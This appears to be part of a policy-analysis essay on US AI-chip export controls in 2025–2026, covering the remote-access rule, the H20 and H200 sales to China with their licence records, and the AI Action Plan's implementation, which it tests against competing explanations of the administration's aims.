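Elsewhere, companies waited for the promised replacement. Tom's Hardware reports that officials withdrew a planned rule in March 2026. Kevin Wolf, the former head of export administration, said that existing trade looked mostly normal, but that companies could not tell whether a country where they planned a data centre would face an embargo a year later. Some companies held back investment, while others hurried to build before US policy changed. Southeast Asia attracted more than $55 billion of investment in 2025.

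### The guidance of May 2026

More than a year after shelving the rule, BIS had to explain which licence requirements still applied. A requirement from 2023 covered companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operated. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same section of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters were unsure whether it had dropped the older one too.

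The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that an exporter still needed a licence to supply chips to, for example, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS added that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

The delay is hard to explain under either version of the race reading. A single page of guidance in May 2025 would have made clear that the ban on supplying Chinese companies' subsidiaries survived. An official who wanted to deny chips to Chinese companies should have issued it at once, and one who wanted American companies to sell freely to everyone else should have been just as keen to show them where the boundary lay.

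The guidance also did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a Malaysian company that owned the chips, a larger gap that BIS had recognised in 2023.

### November 2026: licences for rented computing power

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals with renting chips. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS had used the same procedure for the Diffusion Rule and for its main chip rules since 2022, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the department as rushing.

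An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power across data centres that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work across linked sites. An operator that takes on such a customer after buying its chips must apply for a licence at that point. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

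The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get foreign factories to make advanced processors for them.

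Finally, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips newly needed a licence | Every country, with exceptions for 18 allies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Main limit on computing power | 790 million TPP per middle-group country over three years | 12 million TPP that linked data centres may provide to companies from arms-embargoed countries without a licence |
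| Operators with easier terms | Validated companies | American companies, if the exporter reports the transaction |
| Model weights | Licence for unpublished weights above 10^26 training operations | No control |
| Enforcement | None | From 19 November 2026 |

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

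The Diffusion Rule had placed all five newly restricted countries in its middle group and had also given American operators easier terms. The administration thus restored a small part of the system it had discarded, where it thought diversion was most likely. It also added a direct control on renting.

### Megaspeed and the quarrel over the delay

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports that he resigned after news of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Singapore's Megaspeed International whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed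 provides Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Investigators also suspect it of diverting chips into China. Megaspeed says it takes its export-law obligations "extremely seriously".

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain why BIS released the rule that week, but not why officials wrote it, because a small group in the administration was already preparing such a rule in late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. By November, publishing the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, as The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited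 AI Remote Access Rule* noted.

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was one of those critics. He complained publicly about a related decision, whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 13 November he said the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing it for months, but "Commerce has the pen". He also said that Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s". That is hard to reconcile with the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January had opened the way to licences for the H200, the H100's successor.

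*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) gives a fuller account from unnamed sources, who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed for a year because he feared escalating the trade war with China. They also say that Bessent challenged him about it at a White House meeting after the midterm elections. The Commerce Department denies that the exchange happened. The Federal Register supports part of the criticism, since it shows that the department had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year.

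Commerce defended itself in a joint statement with the Justice Department, saying that it had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had sent agents to check the company's premises in Singapore in June 2025, before Justice took over the criminal case. But a criminal investigation does not explain why the list did not change for any other company either. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

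The quarrel even affected the announcement of the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title follows an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". BIS said there that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

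### Did Washington switch to the market-share version?

The Diffusion Rule looks planned. It continued the direction of the Biden administration's earlier controls, and BIS had spent a year studying the problem with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies. It was also far too large a step to fit Lindblom's method of small changes. The rule put control over where companies built the largest clusters ahead of American sales and the goodwill of partners such as India and Poland. Trump then dropped it, but the change of president is enough to explain that. The next eighteen months, under a single administration, are better evidence of whether policy followed a plan.

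The administration's best defence is that it deliberately replaced rationing chips with pursuing market share. This rationale predates the decision, as required. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the administration wanted American AI to be the world's gold standard and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. The Gulf agreements came three months later, and in July Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI exports. On this view, the lack of a replacement rule is not a failure, because a government that wants Nvidia to sell chips to Malaysia doesn't need a rule about those sales.

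The market-share version does, however, require repealing the old rule. BIS could have done that without Congress or a new system of controls. Leaving the rule in the regulations made customers hesitate over data centres that would have run on American chips, the sales this version is supposed to win. The damage was probably modest, given the investment in Southeast Asia and Wolf's remark that existing trade continued normally. Officials might also have kept the rule as a threat in negotiations, but that explanation is weaker because they did not need the threat in the Gulf, where they could already refuse licences.

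The November rule is also hard to reconcile with the defence, because it required licences for exports to several growing markets. The exemption for American companies is consistent with the defence, since it may steer customers in those countries towards American cloud providers. But Biden's officials had favoured the same companies because they trusted them with the chips, so the exemption could serve either to win customers or to keep the chips in trusted hands. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a day after the rule took effect, Trump said the government would not allow data centres to go to other countries, because China would take them. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials. Unless an order follows, the remark is better evidence of how the administration makes policy than of its aim.

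The denial version explains why the ban on supplying Chinese subsidiaries survived, but not why officials took so long to act on renting. They had known of the gap for three years, and on Trump's account the department may have put good relations with Beijing ahead of acting against Megaspeed. Then, under attack from Congress and from within the cabinet, the administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. That timing is hard to explain if it had been waiting to protect the truce. The administration yielded to whoever was pressing hardest, as drift predicts.

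Lindblom's method accounts best for the content of the November rule. BIS called the control on renting a "logical extension of existing controls", and the new control corrects a known fault in the existing ones. The new country licences also cover five places instead of the whole world. The method accounts less well for how the agencies behaved. Other departments acted as watchdogs, as Lindblom expected, but the published record shows no settlement between them and Commerce. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS said so publicly.

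BIS's decisions on the first licence applications will be a further test of officials' aims. If officials want to keep computing power from Chinese companies, they are likely to refuse most applications from data centre operators that want to continue serving those companies after 17 February 2027. If they mainly want Chinese companies to depend on American technology, they are likely to approve most of these applications.

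## Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China mostly concerns two Nvidia processors, the H20 and the H200. Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023 to fall just under the American export limits. The H200 is far more powerful, with the processing power of the H100 and faster memory. The government did not let Nvidia sell it to China until Trump changed the policy in December 2025. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the administration stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, and then changed its policy to allow sales of the H200, so a change of president cannot explain these changes.

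### From a ban to a share of the revenue

On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors in a filing that officials cited a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The order thus closed a gap in the 2023 rule that analysts had described 17 months earlier. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308.

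The ban lasted three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the White House had approved a restart of sales, which was part of the trade deal over rare earths. Officials began issuing licences. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in exchange for the licences, a bargain that Egypt Independent calls unprecedented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented it as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

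The arrangement was largely informal. Nvidia told investors on 27 August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* (2025) quotes a filing in which the company warned that any such request could lead to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped them any H20s under the new terms, according to AlphaStreet's record of the call. Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

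On 8 December, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. He had met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October and said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also spent months lobbying for the change. Exports of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remained banned.

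Officials collected the 25% differently from the 15%. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, the administration could have the chips brought into the United States on their way to China and charge an import tariff, though a court could still reject this workaround. Officials were muddling through in Lindblom's sense, since they kept the idea of a payment and fixed its weakest part.

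### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for the new treatment if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

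These limits are generous. The same administration had stopped the H20 nine months earlier because of its memory bandwidth, and the new bandwidth limit is over 60% higher than the H20's. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, or 6.7 times the H20's. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire calculates that the rule permits chips 13 times as powerful as before, based on comparing the new TPP limit with 1,600, the old limit for dense chips.

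BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under both limits. The change applies only when the exporter ships from the United States to a user in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips would ship directly from Taiwan or go to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Excluding direct shipments from Taiwan brings the chips through American customs, where the government can charge the tariff.

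The exporter must also certify several things, or the application falls back under the presumption of denial. One is that, for each product, the total computing power sent to China and Macau does not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product first went on sale. All H200s have the same TPP, so the number sent to China and Macau can be at most half the number shipped for US use.

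A second certificate protects American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, not just the model it is exporting. It must also certify that its Chinese orders will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the concern that if H200s for China are made on production lines that Nvidia could use for better chips for American companies, the United States loses computing power while China gains it.

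The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and describe how the buyer will guard them and screen anyone who rents them. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, and it must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. The testing addresses a problem BIS had faced since 2022, when Nvidia began designing special versions of its chips for China, but it does not help with what happens after delivery. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*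 (2026) warns that officials can hardly audit the conditions once the chips are in China.

BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to maintain American technological superiority and to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. In 2022, Jake Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The January rule guarantees a two-to-one lead in each product it covers, plus whatever advantage American companies get from chips that China cannot buy.

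### What half of American sales would add

McGuire cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, so the cap, at half that number, would be about 1 million. Those chips would have a combined TPP of almost 16 billion, about 20 times the three-year allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India or Poland. The cap applies to each product separately, so Nvidia could also apply to sell up to about 1 million H100s, because McGuire estimates that it sold 2 million of those in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers this unlikely in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, since the tariff covers only the H200 and the MI325X.

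According to McGuire, 1 million H200s would let China install 3.5 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as it could with Chinese chips alone. That would be enough chips for the largest AI data centre in the world. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million.

Other researchers reached similar results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) put the cap at almost 900,000 chips, more than double what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a cap of 890,000 and an increase of over 250%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring about the number of chips, but the estimated increases all depend on a forecast of Chinese production, which is hard to predict. A month earlier, McGuire had written in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that 3 million H200s would "at least triple"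 what China could add. By the later estimate, a third as many chips would more than triple it. Even if Chinese factories made twice as many chips as McGuire assumes, the H200s would still more than double the year's additions.

### Licences on paper and chips in China

Until November 2026, outsiders knew little about how BIS applied the rule, because the law normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November, Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, and by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

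EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD received approval to sell 75,000 each to a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou. AMD's share was at least 300,000, which leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia, well below McGuire's estimate of Nvidia's cap. AMD could ship all 300,000 only if it had sold at least 600,000 of the same chip to American customers.

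Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. They account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. McGuire called this "astonishing" in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. The department answered that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. But that does not excuse the 150,000 chips for Tencent, since McGuire had pointed out in January that it was on the list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip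 License* (2026) says that Nvidia had also asked to sell through intermediaries that the committee suspects are smuggling fronts.

McGuire also described the chips as "shipped", but the records mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the committee in July 2026 that companies had shipped "very few" chips under the licences, a quantity he called trivial. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) reports that the two companies had each received 10,000 H200s by August.

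Sales then picked up before stopping. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that she gave no reason. If an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips. A 25% tariff on these sales would have raised about $600 million.

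Reuters had reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue unless the company had not yet booked most of those chips as sales. Either way, far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres than Washington had approved, and the 250% increase did not happen.

That outcome says little about American aims. Washington had approved the sales, and Beijing and Nvidia held them back.

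### Would the sales keep China dependent?

The administration argues that China will rely on American technology for longer if it can buy some. In July 2025, just after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology, while offering them only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

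*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that when a Chinese company buys an H200, its money goes to Nvidia instead of a Chinese chipmaker, and Nvidia can spend it on research for the next generation. Leading Chinese AI companies also keep building their products around American hardware. ITIF supports the sales for these reasons but opposes the 25% fee, which it thinks undermines them. Huang has made a similar case for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

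Opponents reply that the sales arm a rival. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said they risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance". McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so hardware is the only input Washington can use to hold it back. China's premier, Li Qiang, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have both said that a shortage of advanced chips constrains Chinese AI. With enough chips, McGuire adds, Chinese companies could also build data centres abroad that compete with American cloud providers, which would reduce the United States' share of the cloud market.

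The two sides disagree mainly about whether Chinese chipmakers are limited by demand or by production. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, each H200 sold in China takes away an order that would have helped pay for a better Huawei chip. In that case, ITIF is right about the money, and the sale adds less to China's total computing power than it seems to, because the H200 partly replaces a Chinese chip. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, the H200 takes no orders from it, and China gets both chips. McGuire's evidence suggests that production is the limit. In late 2025, Huawei's published plans showed that its next chips would be weaker than its current best, and it could produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's total computing power. As long as that remains true, the 250% is nearly all additional and Huawei loses little revenue.

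This does not refute the dependence argument, because developers who write software for Nvidia's chips may find it hard to switch later, whatever Huawei earns in the meantime. But the argument holds only if China lets itself become dependent. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at CFR, thinks Beijing buys foreign chips to learn from them and replace them. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports support this view. A government that expects the chips to create dependence can import only enough to relieve the worst shortages and keep a market for its own manufacturers.

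McGuire also calls the January rule "strategically incoherent" because it treats exports of advanced chips as a serious danger and then provides a way to permit them. If officials applied the certificates strictly, they would block most or all sales. For example, the memory used alongside AI processors is scarce worldwide, so a company could hardly prove that making more chips for China delays no American order. If officials applied the certificates loosely, the original dangers would remain, since the department has few ways to show that a certificate is false. CNAS likewise considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable.

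The licence records allow a partial check on this prediction. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips during a memory shortage, about 150,000 of them for a company that the Pentagon already considered linked to the Chinese military, which looks much more like loose than strict application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Nvidia instead describes a review that took more than half a year and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts could be true if the review was slow and Kessler wanted it to go faster.

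McGuire's criticism is stronger against the claim that the rule serves one aim than against the rule as a compromise. Nvidia got its sales, the Treasury got a payment, American buyers got priority on supply, and those worried about China got a cap on sales and a ban on Blackwell chips. This fits Lindblom's view that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about its aims.

### What Congress tried

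Members of both parties have tried to limit the sales by law. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December, the same month Trump announced the H200 decision. McGuire points out that BIS took the supply certificate largely from this bill. But the certificate is a promise by the exporter, under a rule that BIS can change at any time.

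Mast's own bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block sales of powerful chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. His committee approved it in January 2026. The remote-access bill that the House passed covers renting chips, not selling them. None of these bills had replaced the January rule by 20 November 2026, when BIS still cited that rule as the basis for its H200 licences.

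Tsebelis's work on veto players would predict this contrast with the executive branch. Trump could reverse three years of policy with a social media post and a rule that took effect without public comment, while a bill would restrict an arrangement he had personally negotiated, and he could veto it. Mast could publish the licence records on his own.

### The five tests

The table shows how the strongest Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to let into China changed over time.

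| From | Strongest permitted Nvidia chip | TPP | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | H20, without a licence | 2,368 | None |
| April 2025 | None as capable as the H20 | Not applicable | None |
| July 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 | 15% of revenue, agreed in August |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | About 15,800 | 25% import tariff |

The denial version of the race reading fits the direction of policy in April 2025, but after that it fits only the continuing ban on Blackwell chips. The market-share version doesn't fit April but does well from July onwards, because each decision allowed China to buy at least as much as the one before. A defender of this version could say that the administration needed a few months to settle on its strategy and then kept to it. That is fair, but the strategy would then have begun with the H20 decision in July, so only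 the later decisions can count as evidence for it.

Lindblom's method of small steps fits the April order better than the move from the H20 to the H200. The April order modestly extended existing controls to fix a known fault. The move to the H200 raised the permitted processing power almost sevenfold in one step, before officials had seen the effects of licensed H20 sales. A cautious incrementalist might have begun with a chip twice as powerful as the H20, or a cap of 5%. The market-share version explains the size of that step better. An official who wanted to keep Chinese customers from Huawei would have to offer something clearly better than Huawei's chips, and the H20 no longer served that purpose well. But the same official would have had little reason to cap sales at half the number that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

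The sales count heavily against the denial version under the test of what gives way. Washington gave up part of its lead in computing power for a trade agreement and a share of the revenue, when it could have kept the chips out by doing nothing. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology at CFR, wrote that the decision indisputably helped a competitor in the short term. The ban on Blackwell chips shows that officials still valued the lead somewhat, though they no longer put it first.

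The market-share version explains the sales only slightly better, because it doesn't account for the payments. A government trying to win Chinese customers would not add 25% to the cost of serving them. The money was also worth little to the Treasury. IAPS estimated that the tariff would bring in $6.5 billion, or about 0.13% of American tax revenue, and the revenue implied by actual sales is a small fraction of that. The payments may have had a political purpose, since a president can more easily defend selling chips to a rival if the public gets a share of the money. They fit deal-making better than either version of the race reading, and Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* describes the H200 decision as part of a "transactional turn".

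The agencies did not act together in the way either version predicts. The Pentagon was listing companies as linked to the Chinese military while the Commerce Department licensed chips for them. Bessent said that Trump wanted China to get nothing above the H100. A week later, with the H200 rule still in force, he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". The Pentagon takes part in licence reviews, so it may have agreed to the sales in private, which would be mutual adjustment as Lindblom described it. But in that case Bessent should have known what the policy was.

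The April ban was a response to a fault in the controls, while the July reversal came with a trade deal. Nothing suggests that officials had found the H20 less useful in a supercomputer than they had thought in April. They had learned that China could withhold rare earths, which was a good reason to bargain but has no bearing on whether the ban was right. The H200 decision followed a summit and a lobbying campaign. Under the market-share version, we would expect the trigger to be news that Chinese chipmakers were winning customers. Huang warned of this, but BIS did not mention it in the January rule. It justified the sales by citing American superiority, and the conditions by citing the need to preserve that superiority.

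The remaining strategy combines selling older chips with withholding the best ones. It can be tested against Lutnick's remark in July 2025, which put the limit at Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Such a limit can rise as Nvidia improves its products, but when Trump approved the H200 five months later, it rose nearly sevenfold, which was more than the products had improved. McGuire worries about where the limit will go next. He calculates that if BIS applied the same 50% formula to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, China could buy 2.5 million of them in 2027 and add more than ten times as much computing power as its own factories could supply.

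## The AI Action Plan and what was carried out

Officials explained few of the Trump administration's chip decisions, so their motives have to be inferred. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, by contrast, the administration set out publicly and at length what it wanted in AI and how it meant to get it. The plan is the best documentary evidence for the view that the administration was racing for dominance. Its 103 recommendations also let outsiders check how far officials acted on their announced aim.

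### What the White House wrote

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the aim of "global dominance" in AI. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security, signed its introduction. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the aim back to an executive order that Trump signed in his first week back in office, in its favourable review *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*.

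The recommendations fall under three pillars. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, openly published models, research, and the use of AI in government and business. The infrastructure pillar covers data centre permits, the electricity grid, chip factories, and the workers to build this infrastructure. The diplomacy and security pillar covers exports, export controls, and tests of AI models for national security risks.

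The AI Action Plan's theory is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. The plan does not explain how this would happen, but its pages on exports suggest a mechanism. Other countries want AI and will buy it from somebody. If they buy American chips, models and applications, their developers will build on those products and their regulators will get used to them. If American companies don't meet this demand, the buyers will turn to rivals, which the plan calls an "unforced error".

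This is the market-share version of the race reading, with the major exception that the White House does not propose to make China depend on American chips. It offers American technology to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", and it wants to stop allies from depending on adversaries.

The AI Action Plan treats "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing as a matter of national security, because advanced computing makes new military capabilities possible. It recommends exploring features that would let officials verify a chip's location, and checking buyers more closely in countries where chips are likely to be diverted. It also calls for new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, since existing controls cover the major machines but miss many of their components. If allies sell China what American companies may not, the plan says Washington should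 use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against them.

The two versions are compatible because they apply to different buyers. From the plan, a reader in July 2025 would have expected growing sales to the Gulf and Southeast Asia and tighter controls on China. Five months later, Trump went against the second expectation by approving the H200 for China. Defenders of the sale can cite the sentence about the largest ecosystem, but hardly the recommendations on exports. Their best argument is that the White House never says how powerful a chip must be before an adversary cannot have it.

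The AI Action Plan does not say what winning the AI race would mean. It opens with a quotation in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Elsewhere the goal is to have the most powerful AI systems, to lead in applying them, or to have the world adopt American standards. A country could build the best model while most of the world runs a cheaper foreign one, or sell so many chips abroad that another country builds the best model. The plan does not rank these goals or set a date, numerical target or budget for reaching them.

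Some recommendations have little to do with any rival. One would sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, and another would help courts deal with faked evidence. Both might be good ideas, but their value doesn't depend on competition with China. At least part of the plan uses the race as a heading for things officials wanted to do anyway.

### What agencies had done after a year

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, audited all 103 recommendations in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the most complete record of what followed. The audit gives credit only for actions the public can verify.

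| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed (an agency had produced a public administrative output) | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The audit's "completed" label is generous, because an agency can earn it by publishing a document, whether or not anyone uses it. Tasks labelled "not publicly verifiable" may have been done, since the plan gave many tasks to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which do much of their work in secret. But even if agencies had finished all 33 of these, the completed total would be 40, well under half. The audit also counts a revised cybersecurity playbook the same as opening federal land to data centres, and it explains little about how it separates partial implementation from work in progress.

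The auditors praise the plan for treating AI as a whole ecosystem, and they blame the slow construction on how hard it has become to build anything in the United States. They also write that the administration had yet to make major revisions to Biden's controls on advanced chips, which is hard to accept because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had opened the way to H200 sales seven months earlier.

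### Why paperwork outran power plants

Agencies made the most progress on tasks they could finish by issuing something. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, negotiated access to commercial AI systems for them.

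Infrastructure moved more slowly. An expansion in Richmond was the first data-centre project to enter FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits on large projects, and a site in Ohio followed. The Department of Energy chose four federal sites for data centres from 16 candidates it had identified in April 2025, before the plan existed. Officials picked a company to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres, delivered power or measurable cut in permitting times that it could attribute to the plan.

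Its explanation is that a department can publish guidance alone, whereas a power line needs money from Congress and the cooperation of utilities, contractors and other agencies. This applies Tsebelis's argument about veto players to construction. Procurement has a similar problem. The government can sign a framework agreement quickly, but a start-up may run through its funding in half the time a first federal contract takes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that four agencies were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI.

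The White House had wanted a financial market in computing power so that start-ups and academics could buy it without long contracts. The government did not create one, but private companies began to fill the gap in August 2026, when Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on platforms to finance computing equipment.

Some of the delayed recommendations were not difficult to carry out. The plan asked the White House science office to bring together companies that make DNA to order, so that they could warn one another about suspicious customers. Organising this would have cost little, yet the auditors found no public sign of it. The controls on chipmaking sub-systems needed only a rule, and BIS has repeatedly issued rules without waiting for public comment. If the auditors are right that the administration had made no major revision to the controls on chipmaking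 equipment either, it failed to act on one of the recommendations that most directly affected China's ability to make its own chips. Officials may have been protecting the trade truce with Beijing rather than pursuing the plan's aims.

### The American AI Exports Program

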